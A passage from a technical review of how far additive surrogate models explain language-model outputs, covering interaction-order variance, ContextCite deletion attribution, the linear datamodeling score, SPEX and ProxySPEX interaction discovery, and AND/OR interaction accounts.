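A value of 9.3 out of 10 therefore means that the contributions vary by about 27% around their mean. The metadata value of 4.0 would result if one field supplied 47% of the total and the other 11 shared the rest equally. In the metadata example, the dominant field is the priority, and the question is whether the model prefers 5 or 7. Since "priority: 5" contains one of the two answers, this field is more relevant than the others, and the model may be repeating a number from the prompt.

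The high effective number for animals mainly shows that the ten positions matter about equally, because all ten slots draw on the same 200 animals. It would still be close to ten if a few animals had large effects in every position and the rest had almost none, so it doesn't show that the animals matter equally. The paraphrase result is more informative on this point, because each slot there has its own sentence and its own set of wordings.

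### All 1,024 lists

The regressions leave open what the unexplained quarter consists of. The full enumeration of 1,024 lists shows this for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the 16 draws took 20 animals from a pool of 2,500, and the question was always the one about 5 and 7. For Qwen2.5-7B, the variance splits as follows:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Number of terms | Share of variance | Average share per term |
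|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 10 | 87.3% | 8.7% |
| Pairs | 45 | 9.5% | 0.21% |
| Order three and above | 968 | 3.2% | 0.003% |

The average main effect accounts for about 40 times as much variance as the average pairwise interaction, so its coefficient is a little over six times as large. Each interaction is tiny, but there are many of them, and together they leave the additive prediction with a typical error of 36% of the standard deviation. Adding all 45 pairs would halve that to 18%. Interactions of orders seven to ten together account for about 0.04% of the variance.

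Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result. Main effects and pairwise interactions together accounted for 95.2% of its variance, with a margin of 0.6 percentage points. In both models, the share of variance also fell steadily with interaction order for lists of 12 and 14 animals. A version with ten sentences, each in one of two wordings, showed the same pattern.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler describe the decline as exponential, but the figures for Qwen suggest that it slows down. The share of variance falls by a factor of about nine from main effects to pairs. At that rate, orders three and above would hold 1.2%, not the 3.2% they actually hold. That is still small enough that a surrogate with main effects and pairs would describe these lists almost completely.

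### Why 87% and 75% do not conflict

The 87.3% and the median R² of 0.75 cover different models and templates. The full enumeration also allows only two options per slot, which is a reason to expect a higher figure from it.

An interaction between two slots averages to zero over the whole pool of animals, but generally not over the two animals drawn for an experiment. Suppose that with "owl" in the first slot, the output is unusually high when the second slot holds "horse" or "trout", and unusually low when it holds many of the other animals. Over the whole pool, this is an interaction. In an experiment that allows only "horse" and "trout" in the second slot, "owl" raises the output with both, so the interaction appears as a main effect.

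If each slot's two options are independent random draws from the pool, then on average half the variance of a main effect remains a main effect, and the other half shifts into the mean of the 1,024 lists, where it no longer counts as variance. For a pairwise interaction, on average a quarter of the variance remains an interaction, a quarter shifts into each of the two main effects, and a quarter shifts into the mean.

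Take a pool in which main effects carry 75% of the variance and pairs carry 25%. With two options per slot, the main effects keep 37.5 and gain 12.5 from the pairs, and the pairs keep 6.25:

additive share = (37.5 + 12.5) / (37.5 + 12.5 + 6.25) ≈ 89%

A model with an additive share of 75% over the whole pool could therefore easily show a share near 87% in the enumeration. Although the enumeration is exact for the lists it covers, it tends to overstate additivity for slots with many options. The regressions are the better guide for those slots, despite their estimation error. The share for Qwen2.5-7B over all animals could still be well above 75%, because its lists also contain interactions of order three and above, which shift by different amounts.

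### Changing the text around the list

All these figures were measured with the rest of the prompt fixed. In a further test on a Qwen and a Llama model, Boix-Adsera and Tessler put the same 1,000 random lists into 16 versions of the sentence that introduces the animals: the original and 15 paraphrases. The question about 5 and 7 stayed the same.

They gave each animal a score, the average log-odds of the lists that contain it minus the average of the lists that don't. They then plotted each list's log-odds against the sum of its animals' scores and fitted a line for each version of the sentence. Rewording the surrounding text shifted the line's intercept but hardly changed its slope, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.46 for Qwen and from 0.44 to 0.48 for Llama.

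Boix-Adsera and Tessler conclude that an animal's effect is robust to rewording. They may be right, but the slopes are weaker evidence for this than they look. In the paper's notation, each version of the sentence has its own set of scores, so if a paraphrase doubled every animal's effect, the scores would double too and the slope would not change. Two different models also have nearly the same slope, which suggests that it reflects the design of the test more than the models. Comparing each animal's score across the 16 versions would be a more direct test.

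A clearer limit is that the formula predicts less well when a list repeats an animal, as Boix-Adsera and Tessler found in a test on eight models. It adds the coefficient of "owl" in the third place to that of "owl" in the seventh, as if a second mention counted as much as a first. It can't represent whether two slots hold the same animal, because it gives each slot a separate effect. If the ten slots were filled independently from 200 animals, about one list in five would contain a repeat.

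### Details that matter to the answer

The details in these templates are not evidence for either answer. A list of animals gives no reason to prefer 7, so a model gains nothing by combining the animals in an intricate way. The details are probably also weak perturbations. High additivity is therefore least surprising with such templates, and it would be risky to assume it for prompts whose parts have to be understood together.

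*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) provides a contrasting case. It varies two prompt features, the fact a model has to recall and the task in which the model has to use it. It measures the log-probability of the correct answer's first token and estimates noise from paraphrases of each prompt. In post-trained models, the interaction between fact and task accounted for 21–23% of the total variance. How well a model recalled a fact therefore depended substantially on the particular pairing of fact and task, in addition to how well known the fact was and how easy the task was overall.

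The interaction's share of the variance grew with training. Early in pretraining it was about 4%, while the task alone accounted for 84%. By the final model, the task's own share had dropped to 3%. This single pair of features interacts more than all 45 pairs of animal slots combined, although the comparison is rough because each animal slot had only two settings.

Earlier work on irrelevant details also seems to be evidence against additivity. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) varied formatting choices such as separators, capital letters and numbering style, and recorded accuracy on a range of tasks. It tested sequences of three formats, each differing from the previous one by a single change. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in 32.4% of the sequences for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for other tasks. Three unrelated numbers in random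 order would do so 33.3% of the time.

Under additivity the figure should be about 50%, if the two changes affect different features and each is equally likely to help or harm. But accuracy only counts right answers, so it hides shifts in log-odds that don't change an answer and exaggerates those that do. Each accuracy was also measured on only 250 samples, so its standard error is up to three percentage points. Where the true differences are smaller than that, noise alone would bring the figure down to a third. The result is good evidence that nobody can find the best format through a series of changes that each raise accuracy, but it is little evidence of whether a current model's log-odds are additive.

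*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* also supports additivity. It tested two alterations, repeating the prompt and asking for step-by-step reasoning, on log-likelihoods as well as test scores. For a fixed set of responses, applying both alterations shifted the log-likelihoods by roughly the sum of the two separate shifts, across a large collection of models. These changes are less arbitrary than a list of animals, since they can affect how well a model performs. However, the plot of this pattern projects the shifts onto the plane of their two averages, so it cannot show any interaction that points out of that plane. The study does not divide the variance by order, and as of early December 2026 no one appears to have published an independent replication of Boix-Adsera and Tessler's division.

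### Models that reason first

Boix-Adsera and Tessler also tested models that reason before they answer, including Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, GPT-OSS-20B and several closed models. The final answer depends on a chain of thought that differs from run to run, so the log-odds can't be read from a single set of logits. The researchers instead sampled one answer per random prompt and fitted a logistic regression, which assumes that effects add in log-odds.

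The answers still shifted when these details changed. Switching from one list of animals to another raised Gemini 3 Flash's probability of choosing 5 from 1% to 99%. Switching from one set of typos to another raised GPT-5.6-terra's probability of answering "yes" to the moral question from 31% to 87%. These shifts are not typical of all questions, because for the closed models Boix-Adsera and Tessler chose combinations where the usual answer was not already nearly certain.

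Large shifts show that the details have a strong joint influence and that the fitted coefficients point in the right direction. They don't measure the additive share, because chance accounts for much of the variation in single sampled answers, and a formula that predicts the direction well could still miss substantial interactions. Properly splitting the variation by interaction order would take many samples. When the two answers are equally likely, estimating the log-odds for one prompt with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 100 samples, so all 1,024 lists would take about 100,000. That is five times what Boix-Adsera and Tessler used to fit each combination for the open reasoning models. Whether reasoning makes a model more or less additive is therefore an open question. A chain of thought could average out small influences, or amplify one of them if the model settles on an answer early.

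### The missing mechanism

Boix-Adsera and Tessler call their finding a major hurdle for interpretability because many methods look for a small number of important tokens or internal features, while here a strong effect can come from many details that are each too weak to stand out. The additive surrogate works well in this case because it lists every contribution, however small, but it describes only how the output depends on the prompt. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suspect that adding up many cues is a core step in how language models work, but they "do not provide a mechanistic explanation". They suggest looking for one in an open model or in a small transformer trained on an artificial task.

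For most pairs of the 16 models, prompts that pushed one model towards an answer also pushed the other the same way, especially within a model family. Boix-Adsera and Tessler propose, but have not tested, that each detail may be weakly correlated with one of the answers in some real sense, and that different models learn the same association. If so, details that are irrelevant to a human reader still have a slight statistical association with the answer in text.

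Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied a closely related preference by looking inside models. They asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30. Any number in that range was acceptable, but in one set of prompts the model gave 17 a 79% probability among the permitted answers. They found a neuron in a late MLP layer that affects this choice and, in 18 differently worded prompts, added a fixed amount to its activation just before the answer.

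The edit changed the log-probabilities of the thirty numbers in much the same way in most of the prompts. To predict the result for one prompt, Huang and Liu took the median change from the other 17 prompts and applied it to that prompt's original probabilities. This gave 89% less error than assuming no change, measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far apart two distributions are. So the effects of the edit and the wording were close to additive. But the prediction missed the case they studied most closely, in which the answer switched from 17 to 15.

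That case also shows where an interaction can arise. Both answers begin with the digit 1, and the edit ended before the model processed that digit, so the edit could affect the second digit only through stored internal state. Huang and Liu intervened on this path by replacing the output of either one attention head or the other heads in the same layer. The two interventions made similar immediate contributions to the answer, but their final effects on the log-odds of 7 against 5 differed by 0.119. Holding the outputs of the later MLP layers fixed reduced this difference to 0.0025, which shows that those layers had responded differently to the two similar contributions.

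The evidence for this last step comes from only two prompts: the selected one and the one new wording, out of twelve, that qualified for the test. Huang and Liu state that they have not established where the preference comes from or found a complete circuit for it. They also changed a neuron rather than a list of words, so their results don't explain why the effects of ten animals add up.

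## Removing parts of a prompt: documents and arithmetic instructions

In other experiments, the prompt contains information the model needs, unlike the animals and typos, which have no bearing on the questions that follow them. Researchers delete pieces of this information to see how the response changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this with documents. It fits an additive surrogate to the effects of the deletions, and later studies often use it as a baseline.

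### Deleting sentences from a document

Suppose that a user gives a model a long article and asks a question about it. Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of the article led to the answer. ContextCite does this in four steps:

1. Record the model's response to the full article.
2. Delete a random subset of sentences, keeping each one with probability one half, and compute the probability p that the model gives the same response to what remains. Repeat this at least 32 times.
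3. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The alternative here is every other response the model could give.
4. Fit a weight wᵢ for each sentence, and read the weights as the sentences' contributions.

The fit minimises

Σ (log-odds − b − Σ wᵢzᵢ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

where zᵢ is 1 if sentence i remains and 0 if it is gone, and b is a constant. This is a LASSO regression. Its penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, whereas the ridge penalty only shrinks them.

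In the paper's main example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence article. The surrogate identifies two sentences that matter. A plot of its predictions against the measured log-odds shows four clusters: both sentences present, only the first, only the second, and neither. Deleting both lowers the log-odds by about the sum of the two separate effects, so the two sentences barely interact.

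The surrogate in this example used only 32 deletions. Ordinary least squares cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but LASSO can if most of the weights are zero. The number of deletions LASSO needs grows roughly as k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter.

LASSO would favour a short list of sentences even if many had weak effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore also deleted sentences one at a time, and usually found that few changed the response's probability by a factor of two or more. However, this threshold also misses weak effects. If each of 98 sentences changed the probability by a factor of 1.1, none would be counted, although together they could change it by a factor of more than 10,000.

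### What the linear datamodeling score measures

To test the surrogate, Cohen-Wang and colleagues make new random deletions and add up the weights of the sentences that remain. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) compares these sums with the measured probabilities:

LDS = Spearman correlation (sum of remaining weights, measured probability)

A Spearman correlation replaces each number with its rank before calculating the correlation. It is 1 if the surrogate puts all the deletions in the right order.

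The main evaluation used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on three datasets: TyDi QA (an average of 166 sentences per context), Hotpot QA (42) and the news summaries of CNN DailyMail (32). Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the scores as high on all three. ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives for every dataset and model, including methods based on attention weights and gradients.

A high LDS is weaker evidence of additivity than a high R², because it ignores the size of the errors. In this invented example, the response needs two sentences together:

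| Sentences kept | Log-odds | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −6.0 | −8.4 |
| first only | −5.9 | −3.5 |
| second only | −5.8 | −3.4 |
| both | 4.0 | 1.6 |

This is nearly an AND gate. The additive predictions are wrong by more than two units in every row, and the additive share is 68%. But the predictions are in the right order, so the LDS is 1. The LDS depends only on the order, so it is the same for probabilities as for log-odds and can't show on which scale the effects add.

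The LDS can also understate additivity. Suppose one sentence has a large effect and the others cause only tiny, unpredictable changes. A surrogate with one weight, for that sentence, would explain nearly all the variance. But it could not rank the deletions within the half that remove the sentence or within the half that keep it, so its LDS would be about 0.87.

On DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, the LDS was lower when Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences. They suggest that a response may depend on more words than sentences, and that words may interact more strongly. The LDS doesn't show whether the lower score comes from the number of words that matter or from the interactions between them.

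Despite these limits, additive surrogates became a reference point for other methods. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) call a surrogate fitted to each example "an oracle of sorts". Their method instead learns one coefficient per attention head from 2,000 training examples, then uses attention weights to predict the effects of deletions in new documents. It performed about as well as fitting a surrogate to each document. Because the comparison uses additive weights as the target, it doesn't test whether the effects of deletions are additive.

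### Questions that need two facts

Hotpot QA is well suited to studying interactions because its questions combine facts from different documents. One question is which artist has worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. For Llama-3-8B's answer, Steven Wilson, ContextCite gave a weight of 1.79 to the sentence with the album's release date and 1.46 to the one that mentions King Crimson. Like Shapley values for single features, these weights don't show whether the two facts interact.

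*CUE-R* (2026) reports a more direct test on 51 HotpotQA questions for which a search had retrieved at least two of the supporting passages. The test scored Qwen-3 8B's answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Removing the first passage lowered F1 by 0.205, and removing the second lowered it by 0.186. Removing both lowered it by 0.493, more than the sum of the two separate drops (0.391).

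A joint drop larger than the sum of the separate drops means that one passage can partly substitute for the other. In 13.7% of the questions, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. *CUE-R* interprets the larger joint drop as a sign that the passages are jointly necessary, but if a question strictly needed both, removing either one would cause as large a drop as removing both.

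Averaging over questions also hides interactions. The average F1 values have an additive share of about 98%, but strict need and substitution produce interactions of opposite sign that cancel when averaged. Because F1 depends on the final answer, it can show an interaction even where the log-odds are additive. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues have since fitted surrogates with interaction terms to the same dataset.

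Cohen-Wang and colleagues themselves expect additivity to fail when several sentences contain the same information. If a response survives as long as at least one of m copies remains, and each copy has an even chance of deletion, then

additive share = m / (2ᵐ − 1)

This is 67% for two copies, 43% for three and 16% for five. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 157 facts in long visual documents and found copies of 59, nearly all on another page. The facts were not a random sample, so they don't show how common copies are in general.

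A model's memory of a fact acts like another copy that the experimenter can't delete. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared models before and after training on the relevant facts. For Llama 3 8B, the two rankings of the same passages had an overlap of only 0.36 to 0.43, depending on the attribution method, where 1 means identical rankings. ContextCite scored 0.42. Trinh and colleagues consider this unfaithful, and point out that the LDS can't detect the problem because it is also based on deletion. This is a fault for someone looking for evidence to verify an answer, but it isn't a failure of additivity, because deleting the sentence that states a fact really does have little effect if the model can supply that fact from memory.

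Some of ContextCite's errors come from having too few measurements. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, keep the additive formula but use earlier results to choose which sentences to include next. With 40 model calls per question on Hotpot QA, deleting their top-ranked sentence lowered the response's log-probability by 0.52, compared with 0.43 for ContextCite's. They also argue that a matrix their method updates at each step captures interactions. The matrix records which sentences the algorithm has tried together but not the results, so it is at best indirect evidence of interactions.

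In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) do not assume additivity. They suppress tokens gradually by adjusting attention, and expand the output in powers of the amount of suppression. They prove that if the higher-order coefficients shrink fast enough, the number of model calls needed to estimate the effect of deleting each token depends on the accuracy required but not on the prompt's length. On Llama-3.2-1B, the coefficients shrank in a way consistent with this condition. This is limited evidence for additivity, because the higher-order terms include the curvature of each token's own effect as well as interactions between tokens. The expansion also starts from the full prompt, while ContextCite deletes half of it.

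### Instructions and examples for one sum

*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) reports R² directly. Every prompt in the experiment ends with "3+2=", preceded by at most one of seven instructions and any subset of ten worked examples. Five of the examples are correct ("1+4=5") and five are false ("2+2=3"). These combinations give 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts.

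Lauziere and colleagues ran all of them on Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. They recorded the probability that the next token is "5", divided by its probability after "3+2=" alone. They fitted one coefficient for each instruction and each example. They added interactions among up to four examples with LASSO and, separately, with forward selection, which adds terms one at a time if they are statistically significant.

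| Adjusted R² | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects only | 72% | 76% |
| With interactions, LASSO | 85% | 80% |
| With interactions, forward selection | 86% | 78% |

The paper's abstract gives the second main-effects figure as 77%. The experiment covers every combination, so the 28% and 24% that main effects don't explain come from interactions, not estimation error.

The two models respond to different parts of the prompt. For Mistral-7B, the coefficients imply that two false examples, "2+2=3" and "1+3=2", account for about 72% of the main-effect variance, and the instructions for only about 3%. For GPT-OSS-20B, the choice of instruction accounts for about 84%. Most of that comes from "Ignore what I say next" and, surprisingly, "Pretend you're a math expert", both of which greatly reduce the probability of "5". These instructions may not make the model worse at arithmetic,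 because the measure covers only the next token, and an instruction also lowers the probability of "5" if it makes the model begin its answer with other words.

In most pairs of false examples that forward selection chose, the second example did less harm than it would have done alone. This positive interaction appeared in 11 of 14 pairs for Mistral-7B and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS-20B. The choice of scale may explain part of this, because a probability can't fall below zero. If two false examples each halve it, the second takes away less than the first.

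The same limit affects the interactions between instructions and examples, which Lauziere and colleagues left out. With the "math expert" instruction, GPT-OSS-20B gives "5" an average probability of only about 4%, so no example can reduce it by much. Without an instruction, the average is about 71%, so examples can reduce it far more. This probably accounts for some of the variance that the larger surrogates do not explain.

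The additive formula also fails at the extremes. For the bare query, the recorded ratio is 1 by definition, but the formula predicts 1.6 for Mistral-7B and 3.3 for GPT-OSS-20B. For GPT-OSS-20B's most favourable prompt, it predicts a probability of about 106%. These errors hardly affect R² because each involves only a few of the 8,192 prompts. A fit to log-odds would at least rule out impossible probabilities.

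### Few terms instead of many

The additive shares of 72% and 76% are close to the median R² of 0.75 that Boix-Adsera and Tessler found for irrelevant details, although the scales differ. Nearly all the slots contributed in their examples with animals and paraphrases, but here the effect is concentrated in fewer parts of the prompt. For the best and worst prompts under the additive formula of Lauziere and colleagues, the effective number of contributing slots, as Boix-Adsera and Tessler measure it, is 6.7 out of 11 for Mistral-7B and 3.3 out of 11 for GPT-OSS-20B. In the Antarctica example, two of the 98 sentences account for nearly all of the effect.

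Here, behaviour is roughly additive and involves few terms, which makes the result easier for a person to use. A reader can check an explanation that lists two sentences, but 20 small contributions are hard to summarise without losing most of the effect. The number of terms depends largely on the material, since an article usually states the answer to a question in one or two places.

### A model's stated reasons

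In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) vary the reasons a model gives for its answer instead of the text it reads. They ask the model to classify a text, such as a film review, and to state a probability and the factors behind it. They combine these into five factors, and the model gives each an importance weight. They then change the weights slightly at random, put them back into the prompt and ask for a new probability. After about 50 changes, they fit a linear surrogate that predicts the stated probability from the weights.

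Across four models and three datasets, the average R² ranged from 0.16 to 0.42. Fitting five coefficients to 50 unrelated points would give about 0.10 by chance, so the lowest values are not far above chance. The fit was better when the model was unsure, with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Chen and colleagues argue that R² is low because the output barely changes when the model is confident, not because the relationship is curved. In support, they report that a statistical test failed to reject linearity for 466 of 529 surrogates. But such a test can easily miss curvature with so few noisy points, and they had already discarded changes large enough for curvature to matter.

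They also rewrote the texts, for example changing "thoroughly uninteresting" to "somewhat engaging", and used the surrogates to predict the model's new probabilities. The correlations between predicted and actual values ranged from 0.70 to 0.99. These correlations were calculated across different texts, which can make them look much stronger than the R² values. A surrogate that repeated each text's original probability could also score highly, because a light rewrite seldom turns a very negative review into a positive one.

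## Masking single words and finding the groups that matter

ContextCite deletes whole sentences and adds up their separate effects. Other researchers mask single words and look for groups of words that act jointly. They also fit additive surrogates for comparison, which give estimates of how much of the model's behaviour is additive on real reviews and documents.

### Too many groups to list

A 300-word film review contains 44,850 pairs of words, about 4.5 million groups of three and about 20 billion groups of five. LASSO can work with few model calls if most coefficients are zero, but a regression with one term for every group of five would still need about 20 billion columns.

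Kang and colleagues designed SPEX (Spectral Explainer) to avoid making this list. It relies on the assumptions that nearly all the Walsh–Fourier coefficients of a model's output are close to zero (sparsity) and that the large ones belong to small groups of words (low degree).

SPEX chooses masks that merge many coefficients into a few sums, then works out which group produced each large sum. For example, a three-word prompt can be coded with xᵢ = +1 if word i is present and −1 if it is masked. If every mask treats words 1 and 2 alike, x₁x₃ always equals x₂x₃, so the experiment can measure only the sum of their coefficients. Repeating the experiment with word 1 flipped in every mask shows which pair has the large coefficient. The measured sum changes sign if the pair is words 1 and 3, and stays the same if it is words 2 and 3.

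For a long prompt, SPEX works as follows:

1. Give every word a random label of eight binary digits. The labels define 256 masks, and words with the same label always appear or disappear together. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, each of which merges the coefficients of a great many groups.
2. Repeat this with selected words flipped in every mask, and record which sums change sign. An error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to repair corrupted data, determines which words to flip. The pattern of signs then identifies a group of up to five words. For a group of three, the basic decoder still works if noise reverses two of the signs.
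3. Subtract each coefficient found from the other sums that contain it. This may leave a single large coefficient in a sum that previously had two, so the search can continue.

If 100 coefficients are large, about two-thirds of them will be alone in their sum at the first attempt. SPEX uses three independent sets of labels, which gives the rest more chances to be alone. The number of masks grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Kang and colleagues used 31,488 masks for prompts of 93 to 215 features and 43,008 for prompts of 974 to 1,992, so explaining one response still took tens of thousands of model calls.

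### ProxySPEX, step by step

Butler and colleagues reduced the number of calls about tenfold with ProxySPEX, which replaces the specially designed masks with random ones and trains a cheap model to imitate the language model:

1. Mask words at random, keeping each with probability one half, and record the output. For n words, Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks, or roughly 5,000 to 20,000 for a 300-word review.
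2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to these outputs. A decision tree makes a prediction by checking in turn whether particular words are present. Boosting adds up hundreds or thousands of trees, fitting each one to the errors that the previous ones left.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients. This calculation is exact and needs no further calls to the language model.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on film reviews and image captions. If it lowers the error in cross-validation, a final regression re-estimates the coefficients that remain.

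For the conversion in step 3, take a tree that outputs 4 if "never" and "fails" are both present and 0 otherwise. The branch with "never" present equals 2 + 2x(fails), and the other branch equals 0. The average of the two branches gives the terms without "never", and half their difference gives the terms with it:

1 + x(fails) + x(never) + x(never)·x(fails)

A tree that checks at most five words along any path can't produce an interaction of more than five words.

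The coefficients describe the trees, so they describe the language model only as well as the trees approximate it. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. They propose a correction that estimates the interactions in the trees' errors and adds them back. Across 54 datasets, their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX. However, the variance of the correction grows steeply with the number of features and the order of the interaction. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, so it helps little with the individual interactions in a 300-word review.

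### Large interactions contain smaller ones

Trees suit this task because of a pattern that Butler and colleagues call hierarchy, in which removing one word from a group with a large coefficient usually leaves another group with a large coefficient. They took the groups with the k largest coefficients for an input and found that, on average, more than 80% of the smaller groups formed by removing one word were also among the k largest.

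The measurements cover 20 examples from each of two tasks. One task uses DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and the other uses CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Neither model generates text, so the finding is not yet established for large language models.

The 80% also includes single words. Removing the only word in a group leaves the empty group, whose coefficient is the mean output, so every one-word group counts as a success if the mean is among the k largest coefficients. Two other measures have the same weakness. The first is the share of large coefficients whose group can be built up one word at a time, in some order, with a large coefficient at every stage. This share was nearly 100%. The second, which is the strictest, is the share for which every smaller group inside the large one also has a large coefficient. This share fell somewhat as k grew, but Butler and colleagues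 still consider it strong support for hierarchy.

Interactions can be hierarchical and still be strong. If each word is present half the time, an AND of three words has eight coefficients of equal size: the mean, three single words, three pairs and one triple. That is a perfect hierarchy, although the three words have an effect only together. The finding is evidence against isolated interactions, whose words have no effect separately. But a tree would have difficulty finding those, because it usually chooses its first word by that word's own effect. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the trees did poorly in an artificial test with ten isolated five-way interactions.

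### How well single words predict the output

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with additive surrogates on three datasets. For film reviews, the features are words and the output is DistilBERT's logit for a positive review. For DROP, the reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, the features are words. For Hotpot QA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, they are sentences. Both question-answering tasks use Llama-3.2-3B. The scores are held-out R², averaged over prompts, on 10,000 random masks each:

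| Prompts | LASSO | Ridge | Ridge with all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.43 | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |
| Hotpot QA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Hotpot QA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

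The LASSO here is LIME, an explanation method that gives more weight to lightly masked prompts. The ridge regression uses uniformly drawn masks, so its R² is close to the additive share when each feature is present half the time. Estimation error is small because a 511-word review has 511 coefficients, estimated from about 39,000 masks.

Single features therefore explain well over half the variance for the reviews, but usually less than half for the two question-answering tasks. Using Shapley values as the coefficients gives far worse predictions, with an R² of −3.94 for reviews of 128 to 255 words. This poor fit isn't evidence of interaction, because Shapley values have to add up to the difference between the full prompt and the baseline, but need not fit the masked prompts in between.

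For the reviews, the interactions are concentrated in a few groups of words. With an average of 100 coefficients, SPEX predicts the model's output for reviews of 256 to 511 words better than an additive surrogate with one coefficient for every word. DROP gives much weaker support for sparsity. At the same length, SPEX leaves 52% of the variance unexplained, only slightly less than the additive surrogate. This unexplained variance may come from many small interactions, from large groups that SPEX can't identify, or from errors in its search. Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse.

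ProxySPEX improved on LASSO by roughly 15–25% on average across four datasets, which were longer prompts from the same three datasets plus a set of images with captions. As Butler and colleagues added more masks, LASSO levelled off while ProxySPEX kept improving, as one would expect if interactions, rather than a shortage of data, limit the additive fit.

The results for reviews are the clearest, but they come from a DistilBERT model fine-tuned for sentiment classification. They show that one small classifier has a few strong word interactions, and they don't measure how a modern language model behaves.

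### Perplexity or its logarithm

For the question-answering tasks, the output is based on the perplexity of the model's original answer. Kang and colleagues use the negative logarithm of perplexity. Butler and colleagues say they use perplexity in their main text but log-perplexity in their appendix, so it is unclear which they used.

The additive share could be very different for perplexity and log-perplexity. Suppose masking any one of ten sentences adds exactly 1 to the log-perplexity, whatever else is missing. The additive share for log-perplexity is then 100%. But each masked sentence multiplies perplexity by about 2.7, so if each sentence is present half the time, the additive share for perplexity is only 36%.

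The table above doesn't have this problem, but log-perplexity can still create interactions that log-odds would not show. Log-probability can't rise above zero, so it barely changes once the model is nearly certain of its answer. For a one-token answer, suppose the log-odds are 6 with two sentences present, 3 with either one and 0 with neither. These log-odds are exactly additive, but the corresponding log-probabilities are about 0, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.69. They look much more like an OR gate, because either sentence is nearly enough, and their additive share is 73%. Some of the interaction in DROP and Hotpot QA may therefore come from the scale.

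### Checking the groups against other evidence

In Hotpot QA, people have labelled the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues checked how many of the sentences in the ten strongest interactions were labelled, and SPEX did better than two older methods. In one prompt of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was between the three labelled sentences.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because SPEX reports interactions, while the labels only list relevant sentences and don't specify how a model should combine them. Overlap with the labels is therefore good evidence that SPEX finds the relevant material, but weak evidence that the model treats those sentences as a group.

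A test on GPT-4o mini goes further and changes the prompt based on what SPEX found. The prompt is a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so nobody needs to pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time when asked whether it is true that "you should not pull the lever". SPEX found a strong interaction among the words "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley".

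*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This shows that the group matters in fluent text as well as masked text. The effects may still be additive in log-odds, because several additive shifts can together change an answer that none of them would change alone.

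### AND and OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and colleagues have developed a different account of word interactions. They select some words in a prompt, usually about ten, and run the model with every combination of them masked. They then describe the output as a sum of logical patterns. An AND pattern adds its effect if all the words in a group are present, and an OR pattern does so if at least one is.

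The AND effects are the Möbius coefficients, measured relative to a prompt with all the selected words masked. As *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) points out, an OR pattern is an AND pattern with the masked and unmasked states swapped.

The sum matches the model's output on every one of the 2ⁿ masked prompts, but this is an identity that holds for any function. Researchers in this programme emphasise the match, and Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, treat it as a theoretical guarantee that the patterns make up the model's internal logic. Yet the match holds even for arbitrary outputs, such as 5 with neither word, 2 with only the first, 9 with only the second and 1 with both. The AND effects are then −3 for the first word, +4 for the second and −5 for the pair, and 5 −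 3 + 4 − 5 = 1, the output with both words.

An AND effect also doesn't imply that some part of the network computes an AND. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) says that the effect describes the network's function as a whole, and that no specific neuron models the relationship.

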